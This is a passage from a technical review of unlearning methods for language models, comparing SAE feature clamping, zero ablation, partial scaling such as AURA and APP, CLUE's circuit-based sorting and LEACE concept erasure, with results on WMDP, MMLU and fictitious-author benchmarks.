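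| Edit | WMDP-Bio accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp on virus and disease features | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Clamp on the refusal feature | 27.2% | 53.5% |

The refusal clamp brought WMDP-Bio accuracy closest to the 25 percent expected from guessing. A negative value pushes the activation away from the refusal direction, so the model probably didn't get this result by learning to refuse. In a separate test, the researchers added an optimized string of text to the question to force an answer from the edited model, but the model produced gibberish. That looks like disruption, although the clamp was much stronger than those in Farrell and colleagues' experiments.

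Targeted edits can also outperform such controls. *ClasSAE* (2026) tested edits on a simple classifier that takes an SAE's reconstructions as input, and compared each targeted edit with a shuffled version. For two existing types of SAE, the shuffled edit lowered accuracy on the forget set more than the targeted one did. For a new type, trained to align its features with the classes, the targeted edit lowered accuracy by about 82 percentage points more than the shuffled one. The benefit of targeting may therefore depend on how well the SAE separates the topic.

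Zero ablation needs a more careful control. *Decodability is Not Causality* compares zeroing its chosen features with zeroing an equal number of random ones, but zeroing a feature that is already inactive does nothing. Unless the random features are active on the same text, zeroing them changes the activation much less than zeroing the chosen features does.

### A Harry Potter feature at three depths

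A small course project on Gemma 2 2B seemed to show that zeroing one feature can be enough for unlearning. Its author searched Gemma Scope for features that responded to "Harry Potter" and zeroed them one at a time, in an early, a late-middle or the last layer. The model then continued more than a thousand prompts based on the books. GPT-4 graded each continuation from 0 to 3 on whether it contained details of the Harry Potter world that were not in the prompt, and the author rescaled the average to between 0 and 1.

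| Feature set to zero | Familiarity score | Loss on web text | Loss on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.177 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Layer 3 | 0.010 | 2.93 | 3.19 |
| Layer 20 | 0.008 | 2.88 | 3.59 |
| Layer 25 (the last) | 0.012 | 2.77 | 3.22 |

The familiarity score fell by more than 90 percent in every case. The author took this as evidence that feature ablation is a viable way to unlearn a narrow topic. The author also suggested that later layers allow more precise edits, because editing them raised the loss on web text less. On Wikipedia text, however, the layer 20 edit did the most damage.

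The loss rose by 0.33 to 0.49, which is suspicious because a feature specific to Harry Potter should be inactive on nearly all web text, and zeroing an inactive feature changes nothing. A likely cause is the SAE's reconstruction error. The project used the software library SAELens, whose *Usage Guide* presents the error term as an option that users switch on to preserve the model's original behaviour. Leaving it out harms predictions even where the feature is inactive.

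The results do not include a run with the SAE in place and no feature zeroed, which would have separated the two effects. This control matters because the unedited model scored only 0.177 and the author judged its continuations low quality, so any edit that made the text worse might have removed the few recognizable details it contained.

Even with that control, the result from the last layer would be weak evidence of forgetting. By then, every attention head and MLP block has already run. The model only has to normalize the activation and compare it with a vector u for each possible next token to get that token's logit. Leaving normalization aside, zeroing the feature changes the logit by

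−f (u · v)

The dot product u · v measures how strongly the feature promotes the token. The feature in layer 25 promotes words such as "Hogwarts", "Dumbledore" and "Voldemort", so zeroing it makes those words less likely, much as putting them on a list of discouraged words would. By layer 25, the model could already have recalled everything it knew about the books.

The early edit could have interfered with recall, since 22 layers still had to run after it. But it lowered the score to 0.010, almost the same as the 0.012 after the edit in the last layer, so we can't tell from the score whether the model failed to recall the knowledge or only failed to say certain words. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports a clearer separation in Gemma 3, where ablating one French feature stopped the model from producing French but left its comprehension intact.

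Multiple-choice tests give nearly the opposite result for late layers. When *SAEBench* clamped biology features at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, the unlearning scores were close to zero for SAEs of every size. This may be because the model only has to output a letter. Late in the network, a biology direction may have little influence on the choice between A and C, while a Harry Potter direction strongly influences whether the model writes "Hogwarts". Edits at similar depths can therefore look like complete forgetting or none at all, depending on what the model has to write in the test.

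### What a failed zeroing can show

If zeroing feature 9163 leaves the answer unchanged, the experiment shows only that the model could answer this question without that feature at that layer. The feature may still carry the knowledge. The result rules out an AND gate in which the feature is a necessary input, but not most of the other ways knowledge can be spread.

The feature may supply only part of the answer's score, as the largest contribution did in the earlier example of 4, 3 and 2. Backups and later layers may also make up for its loss, or attention heads in the first nine layers may have copied the relevant information to other tokens before the edit.

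Several SAE features in the same layer may also represent overlapping parts of a concept, and some of the concept may be in the SAE's error term. *SAEBench* also describes feature absorption, in which a feature fails to respond to some examples of its own concept because a more specific feature responds instead. A feature for words beginning with S might be active on only 95 percent of such words. Zeroing it would leave the concept in place for the other 5 percent, where more specific features represent it.

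Answer probabilities can also barely change when knowledge is partly lost. If the right answer's logit is 8 higher than that of the only other likely answer, its probability is about 0.9997. Reducing that lead to 5 would still leave the probability at about 0.993, a drop that would be hard to see on a graph.

For the bat question, though, Farrell and colleagues report that the correct answer's logit started to fall only between clamp values of −10 and −15. If the feature simply added to the logit, the logit should have fallen steadily from the first step. The late fall suggests that little of the logit depended directly on this feature, or that later layers compensated until the clamp became too strong. It is also consistent with a large clamp disrupting the computation. The result from one question is not enough to decide between these explanations.

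A successful clamp does not show that the editor has found every feature that represents a concept. *SAEBench* points out that steering a few features can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many, whereas zeroing removes the concept's influence completely only if the editor has found them all. For this reason, two of its tests zero between 5 and 500 features and check whether a simple classifier can still detect the concept. The classifier reads the edited activation directly, so later layers cannot compensate. Zeroing is therefore a demanding test of whether a set of features is complete, though it does not reliably show whether any one of them matters.

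Failing to remove a behaviour by zeroing features does not prove that the behaviour is spread across the model. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) studied a model that had learned an unwanted behaviour from training examples that warned against it. Zeroing four features that were more active in the relevant contexts left the behaviour at 88 percent. The author concluded that the behaviour was distributed over several features and pathways, and that backup circuits had compensated. But amplifying the same features by a factor of two or five had no significant effect either, which would also be expected if they had little to do with the behaviour.

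Fine-tuning the model with those features held at zero reduced the rate to 0 percent, which shows that changing the weights could remove the behaviour from the outputs. But fine-tuning can change many parts of the model besides the four features, so this result doesn't show that backups caused the first attempt to fail.

A better test of how widely knowledge is spread is to reduce many features together without forcing any of them negative. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) brought the 50 to 500 features most specific to a fictitious author close to zero. In Llama 3.2 1B, with SAEs of about 64,000 features, the loss on the forget set rose on average about six times as much as the loss on the retain set. No layer was consistently the best one to edit.

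So an edit that adds no opposing vector can still be selective when it covers enough features. It is less clear how much the model forgot, because a ratio of six could come from two large increases in loss or two tiny ones. The edited reconstruction also replaced the whole activation, so some of the increase in loss may have come from the SAE's error. The model had also learned these facts in recent fine-tuning, which may have stored them differently from knowledge from its original training.

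## Scaling features down in part

Partial scaling weakens an activation by multiplying it by a factor between 0 and 1. It makes more sense for edits to hundreds or thousands of neurons at once, where damage to other knowledge becomes the main problem. Zero ablation of a single feature can already change too little, so a milder edit to that feature seems unlikely to help.

Suppose ten neurons each contribute 1 to an unwanted answer's score, and the damage an edit does elsewhere grows with the square of the change to each neuron. Zeroing five of them lowers the score by 5 and does 5 units of damage. Halving all ten also lowers the score by 5 but does 10 × 0.5² = 2.5 units of damage. Real damage may not follow a square law, but whenever it grows more than proportionally with the change, many small changes do less damage than a few large ones for the same drop in the score.

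### One neuron, several typical strengths

A second reason for partial scaling is that one neuron can respond to several concepts at different strengths. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, studied this in BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B, using texts labelled by attributes such as news topic or emotion. They use "neuron" to mean one entry of a layer's output vector, not a unit inside an MLP block. In GPT-2, the 30 percent of neurons most active for positive film reviews overlapped by more than 60 percent with the 30 percent most active for negative ones.

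The researchers then plotted each neuron's activations on texts about one concept at a time. The activations usually formed a bell-shaped curve, and for the most active neurons the curves for different concepts had different centres and overlapped little. One neuron in Llama responded mainly to science and technology news. Activations near the centre of its curve came from articles about computer chips. Articles near the upper end also had a business side, such as subscription plans for wireless internet, and those near the lower end touched on sport or world affairs. An edit that depends on activation strength could therefore target one topic and largely spare the others.

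The curves are not always so distinct. They overlapped most for the least active neurons, and in GPT-2 they began to separate only around the fifth or sixth layer.

### Three ways to choose the factor

The simplest approach gives each neuron one fixed factor. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, developed such a method, AURA, to make models produce less toxic language. It measures how well each neuron distinguishes toxic sentences from harmless ones by its AUROC, which is the probability that the neuron is more active on a random toxic sentence than on a random harmless one. The factor is

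α = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5)

AURA leaves a neuron's activation unchanged if its AUROC is 0.5 (chance) or lower. It halves the activation at 0.75 and sets it to zero if the neuron distinguishes the sentences perfectly. Because each neuron's scaling factor α is fixed, an editor can build it into the model by multiplying one row of a weight matrix and the matching bias by α.

Haider and colleagues instead use range-based suppression, which sets a neuron to zero only when its activation is within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for the target concept, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the neuron's activations for that concept follow a normal distribution, this range covers almost 99 percent of them.

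Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, combine the two ideas in Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), which calculates a separate factor for every activation. It first estimates how likely it is that an activation x came from the target concept t:

π(x) = f_t(x) / Σ_c f_c(x)

Here f_c(x) is the density of concept c at x, or how common activations close to x are in text about c. The sum runs over all the concepts, including the target, and the formula assumes that they are equally likely beforehand. APP then changes the activation to

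x′ = (1 − π(x)) · x  if |x − μ| ≤ 2.5σ

x′ = x  otherwise

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activations for the target concept. Outside this window there are few examples, so the estimated densities are unreliable.

For example, suppose the target's density at x is 0.30 and the densities of the other concepts add up to 0.10. Then π(x) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, and APP keeps a quarter of the activation.

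The next table compares the methods on an imaginary neuron with two concepts. Its activations are normally distributed, with a mean of 3 for the target concept and 1 for the other, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. Its AUROC is therefore about 0.92.

| Original activation | Zero ablation | AURA | Range-based suppression | APP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (typical of the other concept) | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.88 |
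| 2 (equally likely from either) | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 (typical of the target) | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 6 (far above both) | 0 | 0.94 | 6 | 6 |

APP is the only one of the four methods that preserves most of the other concept's typical activation while removing most of the target's. Range-based suppression fails here because the other concept's average lies within the target's range. But both methods leave an activation of 6 unchanged, even though it almost certainly came from the target. This would seldom matter for a neuron with normally distributed activations, but it could matter more for one that occasionally fires very strongly.

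APP's factor also depends on which concepts the editor lists. If the editor in the earlier example added another concept with a density of 0.20 at x, π(x) would fall to 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5, and APP would keep half the activation instead of a quarter. News articles come with a short list of topics, but a fact about a virus has no such list of alternatives.

### Toxic language

Suau and colleagues compared zeroing with halving in MPT-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. They ranked neurons by AUROC and edited more and more of them, measuring the toxicity of the model's continuations and its perplexity on Wikipedia. (Perplexity is another way to express loss. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among seven equally likely tokens.)

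Zeroing a small number of neurons reduced toxicity somewhat, but zeroing more than about 2,000 made both perplexity and toxicity worse. Halving them worked better and could be applied to about 4,000 neurons without this harm. The best combination of scaling factor and number of neurons cut toxicity by a factor of 2.3 and raised perplexity by 0.92. Weakening randomly chosen neurons raised perplexity but hardly changed toxicity, so the choice of neurons mattered.

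AURA doesn't require finding the best combination for each model, but it didn't always beat zeroing. The table gives toxicity scores for four models of about 7 billion parameters, with the change in perplexity in brackets.

| Model | No edit | Zeroing | AURA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 (−0.01) | 0.180 (+0.52) |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 (+0.06) | 0.187 (+0.34) |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 | 0.131 (+1.94) | 0.218 (+1.98) |
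| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.103 (+0.54) | 0.173 (+0.72) |

In Llama 2 and Mistral, zeroing reduced toxicity more than AURA and raised perplexity slightly less. AURA's only clear advantage in these models was on common-sense questions, where zeroing lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 53.1 to 48.9 percent and AURA lowered it only to 52.9. AURA's strength seems to be that it works reasonably well without tuning.

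### News topics and word classes

Haider and colleagues tested range-based suppression by trying to make Llama 3.2 3B fail on one news topic at a time. Zeroing 30 percent of the neurons in the second-to-last layer lowered accuracy on the target topic by 93 percentage points, but it also lowered accuracy on the other topics by 66 points and raised perplexity on Wikipedia from 7.0 to 12.8. Range-based suppression had the same effect on the target topic and did less damage elsewhere, though it still lowered accuracy on the other topics by 48 points and raised perplexity to 8.0.

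In a broader comparison, Fereidouni and colleagues edited both neurons and SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their five datasets covered parts of speech, named entities, news topics (AG News), emotions and encyclopedia categories (DBpedia).

They first measured how distinct the concepts' activation curves were. Their separability score for one neuron or feature is

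D = √[(H(M) − average of H(f_c)) / log₂ k]

Here k is the number of concepts, H is entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is), and M is the average of the k curves. D ranges from 0, when all the curves are identical, to 1, when no two overlap. A layer's score is the average of D over its neurons or features.

SAE features scored higher than the models' own neurons on every dataset. On AG News, Gemma's neurons scored 0.366, while an SAE with about 65,000 features, of which 93 were active on an average token, scored 0.709. But the researchers also set D to 1 when only one concept activated a feature. SAE features are inactive most of the time, so some of the difference may come from features that respond to a single concept, rather than from features that respond to several at clearly different strengths.

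To test removal, the researchers edited the last layer just before the model produced its answer, and only at the token for the label. They compared APP, AURA, range-based suppression and a graded version of it with full masking, which zeroes the neurons or features most active for the target concept. In Gemma, full masking apparently covered the top 20 or 30 percent, depending on the dataset. The researchers measured selectivity as the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the others. They also calculated it for confidence, the probability the model gives to the right label.

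Four SAEs for Gemma, five datasets and two measures gave 40 selectivity scores for each method. Full masking was the worst of the five methods on 36 of them, and it raised perplexity the most in every case. One of the four exceptions was accuracy on AG News with the SAE described above, where full masking seemed to do as well as APP:

| Result on AG News | APP | Full masking |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost on the target topic | 0.624 | 0.674 |
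| Accuracy lost on other topics | 0.022 | 0.071 |
| Accuracy selectivity | 0.601 | 0.602 |
| Confidence lost on the target topic | 0.412 | 0.434 |
| Confidence lost on other topics | −0.031 | 0.428 |
| Confidence selectivity | 0.442 | 0.006 |
| Increase in perplexity | 0.230 | 4.763 |

Full masking reduced the model's confidence in the right answer almost equally for every topic. Accuracy doesn't reflect most of this damage. The right labels for non-target topics usually still scored highest, so accuracy on those topics fell only a little. On parts of speech, full masking lowered accuracy by 67.6 points on both the target word class and the others, for a selectivity of zero.

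APP raised perplexity less than any other method in all 25 comparisons on Gemma, including those on the model's own neurons. AURA had the best accuracy selectivity in 14 of the 25. Fereidouni and colleagues point out that both methods take the other concepts into account, while range-based suppression is based only on the target. Taking the other concepts into account may matter more than having a separate factor for each activation.

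Editing SAE features doesn't always disturb a model less than editing its neurons. In the DeepSeek model, APP raised perplexity by at most 0.27 when it edited neurons, but by 1.3 to 7.1 when it edited SAE features. The SAE edits were still more selective on most measures.

Across both models, accuracy selectivity tended to be higher when separability was higher. The correlation was 0.771 for the average of the four partial methods and 0.657 for full masking. Fereidouni and colleagues take the difference as evidence that partial methods make better use of separable activations. This is plausible, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence, because there were only about 35 combinations of dataset and representation, and many of them shared a model or a dataset.

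### Why zeroing can do both too little and too much

Zeroing features had too little effect in Farrell and colleagues' work and too much in Fereidouni and colleagues'. These results are compatible because the edits differed greatly in size. Farrell and colleagues zeroed one feature halfway through the model, while Fereidouni and colleagues' full masking zeroed a large share of the features in the last layer, where no later layer could compensate.

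Partial scaling helps with the second problem but not the first. Halving the natural selection feature from Farrell and colleagues would move the activation only half as far as zeroing it, so there is little reason to expect a better result. A weakened signal may also remain readable. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) scaled a feature's output in a toy network to one seventeenth of its original size, and the feature remained exactly as detectable as before.

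The two studies also tested different things. Farrell and colleagues asked the model a question about biology, whereas Fereidouni and colleagues asked it to assign a label. A model that can no longer label an article as business news may still be able to state every fact it could before about the companies in the article. Like the Harry Potter edit in the last layer, this edit is made too late in the model to affect more than the final choice of words. Word classes are even less like the facts that people usually want removed. These experiments are good evidence that partial scaling can disrupt one category with limited side effects, but they don't show that it can remove factual knowledge.

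### Tests on facts

Hatua and colleagues' experiment on fictitious authors is closer to real unlearning. For each selected feature, they subtracted its average activation on text about other authors from its average on text about the target author. They then rescaled these differences to a number c between 0 and 1 and multiplied each feature's activation by

w = exp(−4c)

The feature most specific to the author kept about 2 percent of its activation, one halfway along the scale kept about 14 percent, and the least specific of the selected features kept all of it. Like AURA, this method partially scales features down using a fixed factor for each one, but it measures specificity differently.

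The edit had a large effect on the target author, but it also made the model worse at predicting text it was supposed to retain. In Llama 3.2 1B with the largest SAEs, Hatua and colleagues report that perplexity rose by 132.7 on the forget set and by 23.8 on the retain set. With the smallest SAEs, the increases were 8.2 and 3.0. Larger SAEs therefore made the edit more selective in this model but also increased the damage to the retain set. The researchers didn't test zeroing the same features, so their results don't show whether scaling the features down only in part reduced the side effects.

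Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, used the same kind of facts in three models with roughly 1 to 2 billion parameters. They subtracted the contributions of selected SAE features from the activation, with an adjustable strength α:

h′ = h − α Σᵢ fᵢ(h) vᵢ

An α of 0 leaves the features unchanged, 0.5 halves them, 1 zeroes them, and anything larger pushes the activation the opposite way. To tune the method, the researchers first tried α values of 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, then searched more finely around the best one. The first round therefore tested neither partial scaling nor zeroing.

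Ordinary SAE features did not work well at any strength tested. The tuning score was roughly the probability of correct answers the model should keep minus the probability of those it should lose. Ordinary SAEs reached 0.07, 0.09 and 0.31 in the three models. Other SAEs were trained with an extra objective that rewarded similar features for different wordings of the same author's facts, and different features for other text. These reached 0.52 to 0.53, about as high as RMU.

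Zehavi and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary SAE training rewards features for reconstructing as much of the activation's variation as possible, and one author's facts account for very little of it. In one layer of a Qwen model, they compared the three strongest directions of variation in background text with the three strongest that remained in forget-set text after removing the background directions. The background directions had about 329 times as much variance. An ordinary SAE may therefore mix the author's facts into broader features. Scaling those features down more gently would reduce the damage to other knowledge but would also remove less of what the editor wants the model to forget.

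There is even less evidence on hazardous knowledge. Hatua and colleagues leave WMDP to future work, and Zehavi and colleagues have not yet completed a test on WMDP-Bio. There seem to be no published WMDP results for AURA, range-based suppression or APP. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) has the nearest result. It reports that editing Zephyr-7B's activations lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1 to 26.5 percent and MMLU accuracy by less than one point. But that method redirects activations instead of shrinking them, so its success is not evidence that partial scaling would work.

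## Why removing one thing can damage or block another

Partial scaling can limit the damage an edit does to other knowledge, but can't always prevent it. When the same component supports both the knowledge being removed and knowledge that should be kept, there may be no way to change that component that removes one without damaging the other.

Suppose an editor can switch each component on or off. Stopping the target output and keeping the retained output working conflict if no combination of settings does both. The table shows every combination for three components, with two possible targets and one retained output.

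| A | B | C | Target 1: A OR B | Target 2: A AND B | Retained: B AND C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | works | works | works |
| on | on | off | works | works | fails |
| on | off | on | works | fails | fails |
| on | off | off | works | fails | fails |
| off | on | on | works | fails | works |
| off | on | off | works | fails | fails |
| off | off | on | fails | fails | fails |
| off | off | off | fails | fails | fails |

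The retained output works in only two rows, both with B on. Target 1 also works in those rows, because B alone activates it. The editor would need B off to stop target 1 and on to keep the retained output, so the two goals conflict. In the fifth row, switching off A stops target 2, and the retained output still works. In general, the goals conflict exactly when the retained output never works without the target also working.

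Removing one output doesn't always damage another that shares a component with it. Suppose two gates share one input and each also has an input of its own. They conflict only when the target is an OR gate and the retained output is an AND gate, because stopping an OR gate means disabling all its inputs, including the shared one, and an AND gate needs all its inputs to work.

A conflict also depends on which edits are possible. If B is a whole MLP block, some of its neurons may serve only the target and others only the retained output. In that case, an editor that can change neurons separately avoids the conflict.

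### Sorting components with CLUE

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, turned their earlier work on AND, OR and ADDER gates into an unlearning method. They first extract one circuit for the forget set and one for a retained task. They then translate each gate into clauses, which are short lists of statements of which at least one must be true. For a gate C = A AND B, the clauses are

(not A, or not B, or C) and (A, or not C) and (B, or not C)

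Two more clauses require the forget circuit's output to be false and the retain circuit's output to be true. A program called a satisfiability solver then looks for values that make every clause true. Components with the value 0 are "forget neurons" and those with the value 1 are "retain neurons". If there is no complete solution, the components without a consistent value are "conflict neurons". For target 1 in the table, A is a forget neuron, C is a retain neuron and B is a conflict neuron.

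Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model to give answers such as "I don't know" to prompts from the forget set. They train the forget neurons for one pass through the data with this forget goal alone, then the conflict neurons for five passes with both the forget and retain goals.

The paper's introduction uses an OR gate to describe a capability that disappears after an edit to just one of several neurons. The truth table shows that this is an AND gate, and the paper's appendix gives the correct rules.

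The labels are not always unique. If the target is A AND B and the retained output is A OR B, the editor can switch off either component, so which one is labeled a forget neuron depends on the solver. The "neurons" are also whole parts of the circuit, such as an MLP block or one of an attention head's matrices, and so are much larger than single neurons. The abstract of the conference version of *CLUE* calls them "nodes (neurons)".

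ADDER gates don't fit this on-or-off logic. CLUE treats them as OR gates in the forget circuit, where every input must be switched off, and as AND gates in the retain circuit, where every input must be kept. This combination is the most likely to create a conflict. In the earlier example of components that contribute 4, 3 and 2 to an answer's score, switching off the first two leaves a score of 2, which is too low for the model to give the right answer. CLUE would still require switching off the third, and would classify it as a conflict neuron if the retained task needed it. Since recall of simple facts seems to follow the ADDER pattern, CLUE may count many conflicts that an editor could avoid.

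The next table shows how CLUE divided the components of Zephyr-7B when the forget set was WMDP's cybersecurity part (WMDP-Cyber).

| Retained task | Forget neurons | Conflict neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 15.7% | 32.3% |
| SST-2 (whether a text is positive or negative) | 3.7% | 44.2% |
| RTE (whether one text follows from another) | 5.0% | 43.1% |
| Bool (evaluating logical expressions) | 3.9% | 44.1% |

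The two shares add up to about 48 percent in every row. This suggests that the forget circuit stayed the same and that the retained task only changed how much of it was in conflict. The biology part of WMDP gave almost the same numbers as the cybersecurity part, with 3.9 percent forget neurons and 44.1 percent conflict neurons for SST-2. Much of the overlap may come from components that the model needs to process any text, since circuits that mainly reflected subject knowledge would probably differ more between biology and cybersecurity.

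### How well CLUE works

CLUE brought accuracy on WMDP-Cyber close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, but it badly damaged the model's other abilities. The model's average score on a set of general tests was 0.624 before unlearning.

| Retained task | WMDP-Cyber accuracy after | Retained task, before and after | Average on general tests after | MMLU accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande | 30.3% | 72.9% → 99.2% | 0.458 | 41.0% |
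| SST-2 | 26.7% | 72.7% → 91.0% | 0.388 | 23.9% |
| RTE | 25.6% | 70.3% → 78.6% | 0.436 | 40.7% |
| Bool | 27.6% | 55.5% → 50.5% | 0.434 | 37.1% |

When SST-2 was the retained task, the model did no better than guessing on MMLU. So its low score on WMDP-Cyber is weak evidence that it forgot cybersecurity in particular, because it may have lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions in general. Accuracy on three of the four retained tasks rose well above its original level, so the fine-tuning must have taught the model those tasks as well as protecting what it already knew.

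The model's WMDP-Cyber accuracy before unlearning is also uncertain. The CLUE paper's numbers imply 55.5 percent, but the work on gated activation redirection reported 43.1 percent for Zephyr-7B. If the lower number is right, CLUE removed much less than it appears to have.

CLUE changed 55 to 58 percent of the parameters, depending on the forget set. The other localization methods in the comparison changed more, 74 to 90 percent, but CLUE's edit was still hardly local. On WMDP-Cyber, its average on the general tests was only 0.004 to 0.038 higher than the best competing method's. Chen and colleagues did not compare it with RMU, which lowered MMLU accuracy by only one point in the same kind of model.

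The researchers also removed parts of the method in the test with SST-2. Skipping the stage that trains forget neurons raised accuracy on WMDP-Cyber by 4.5 points, so training the conflict neurons accounted for about 24 of the 29 points of apparent forgetting. This is expected when conflict neurons make up most of the forget circuit. Letting the second stage change the whole model instead of only the conflict neurons had little effect on forgetting but lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 26.4 points.

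Restricting the edit clearly protected the retained task. The ablations don't include a random selection of the same size, so they don't show how much of this protection came from the logic and how much from changing fewer weights. In another test, CLUE outperformed the other localization methods when all of them changed the same share of parameters, which is some evidence for the logic.

After unlearning, the share of conflict neurons for SST-2 fell from 44.2 to 28.0 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that training moved the two circuits apart. But the edited model gives different answers to the forget prompts, so the new forget circuit may show how it produces those answers rather than where the old knowledge went.

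Adding retained tasks made unlearning harder, as the definition of conflict predicts, because each new task can only rule out more settings. When the researchers went from one retained task to ten, the model forgot less, though its general performance improved.

### How common shared components are

Other methods also find a lot of sharing, though they define it differently. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) sorted the weights of image classifiers by importance and found that 59 to 95 percent of the capacity in use served both forgetting and retention. Deleting only the weights specific to the forget set would have changed almost nothing. In OLMo-1B, a language model of about a billion parameters, *SIMU* (2025) counted 1,768 neurons critical only to the forget set and 14,968 "dual" neurons critical to both the forget and retain sets. Those counts are rough, because the reported overlap between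 two of its selections is larger than one of the selections. The forget and retain examples in that test were also very similar.

*Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) found the opposite in a test with TOFU's fictitious authors, where most of the neurons it selected were specific to the forget set. Its method looks for such neurons, so the result shows that they exist but not that they hold all the knowledge. In a Phi model, reducing the selection from the top 5 percent of neurons to the top 1 percent lowered the score for retained abilities from 0.38 to 0.08, because the method compensated by suppressing the neurons still selected more strongly.

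Unlearning seems to have worse side effects when the knowledge to be removed overlaps with the knowledge to be kept. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) found that retained knowledge was damaged more in models where the two overlapped more.

Fine-tuning can run into the same problem even when no one has listed the shared components. Many unlearning methods raise the loss on the forget set while trying to keep the loss on the retain set low. Each loss has a gradient, the direction in weight space in which it rises fastest. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) measured the cosine between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine was positive in every setting tested, so a small step that raised the forget loss as fast as possible also raised the retain loss. It was low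 when the model had to forget a whole class of examples and high for TOFU.

One solution is to take only steps at right angles to the retain gradient, which leave the retain loss unchanged to a first approximation. If r is the cosine between the forget and retain gradients, the best such step raises the forget loss √(1 − r²) times as fast as an unrestricted step of the same length. That is 80 percent as fast when r is 0.6, 44 percent when it is 0.9, and zero when it is 1. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves a related result that applies to individual directions in a weight matrix. In directions where forgetting and retention conflict strongly enough, any update that helps one must harm the other.

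### Removing one of two overlapping directions

The same square root appears when an editor removes a direction from the activations. Let v be the direction of a feature B that should go and u the direction of a feature A that should stay. Both have length one, and their cosine is r. The simplest edit is directional ablation, which removes a piece of length |r| from u, so by Pythagoras' theorem

squared length of A that remains = 1 − r²

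For example, take v = (1, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8). Removing everything along v turns u into (0, 0.8), which has a squared length of 0.64.

Unless the two directions lie on the same line, a different linear edit can remove B completely and leave A exactly as it was. To see what this costs, let s = (0, 1), which is at right angles to v. Then u = 0.6v + 0.8s. The edit has to turn v into zero and leave u unchanged, so it must turn s into u / 0.8 = (0.75, 1). That vector has a length of 1.25, so the edit stretches anything that happens to lie along s by 25 percent. Samanta and colleagues proved that, in general, an exact separation must stretch some direction by at least

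1 / √(1 − r²)

| Cosine between A and B | Squared length of A left after simple removal | Minimum stretch for exact separation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 7.09 |
| 1 | 0 | impossible |

The stretch matters because it may also amplify other features and noise that lie along the same direction. But an edit that removes B completely without stretching anything must change A's direction vector by at least 56 percent of its length when the cosine is 0.9.

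If the cosine between two features is 0.1, removing one reduces the other's squared length by only 1 percent. Most pairs of features are nearly at right angles, so superposition doesn't make every edit destructive. Damage occurs when other features are close to the target, or when changing many features at once has a large combined effect, as with the larger clamps discussed earlier.

These formulas describe lengths inside the model and don't directly predict errors in its output. They also apply only to linear edits, which treat an activation and its opposite the same way.

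### Concepts that occur together

Two pieces of knowledge can be hard to separate because they occur together in the data, even if the network has plenty of space for both. Research on linear concept erasure shows this most clearly. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that prevents any linear classifier from detecting a concept, such as a person's gender, in a set of activations. The paper proves that linear classifiers fail to detect the concept exactly when the average activation is the same for examples with and without it, or equivalently, when no entry of the activation vector covaries with the concept.

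Many edits achieve this, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least on average. Its formula is

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, a step called whitening. P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from the original activation. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting the concept's direction is the same edit as LEACE when the activations already average zero and vary equally in all directions.

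The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so a more flexible one may still detect the concept. It is also exact only for the examples used to calculate the edit.

LEACE's side effects can be small or large, depending on what it removes. Removing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies lowered accuracy at predicting the person's profession only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. But removing parts of speech (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) at every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. Grammar is useful for predicting almost any text, so nearly everything the model does depends on it.

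An older method with the same guarantee raised the loss to 3.24, so about 59 percent of its damage was avoidable. Bad side effects alone therefore do not show that two goals conflict.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found a conflict that no choice of method can avoid. They studied chest X-rays in which the presence of a chest tube is private information and the task is to diagnose a collapsed lung. The two are strongly associated. Suppose that an edited representation gives no linear clue to the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Let m₁ be the average representation for patients with a collapsed lung and m₀ the average for the others. If p₁ is the share of patients with a tube who have a collapsed lung, and p₀ is the same share among patients without a tube, then the average difference between patients with and without a tube is

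(p₁ − p₀)(m₁ − m₀)

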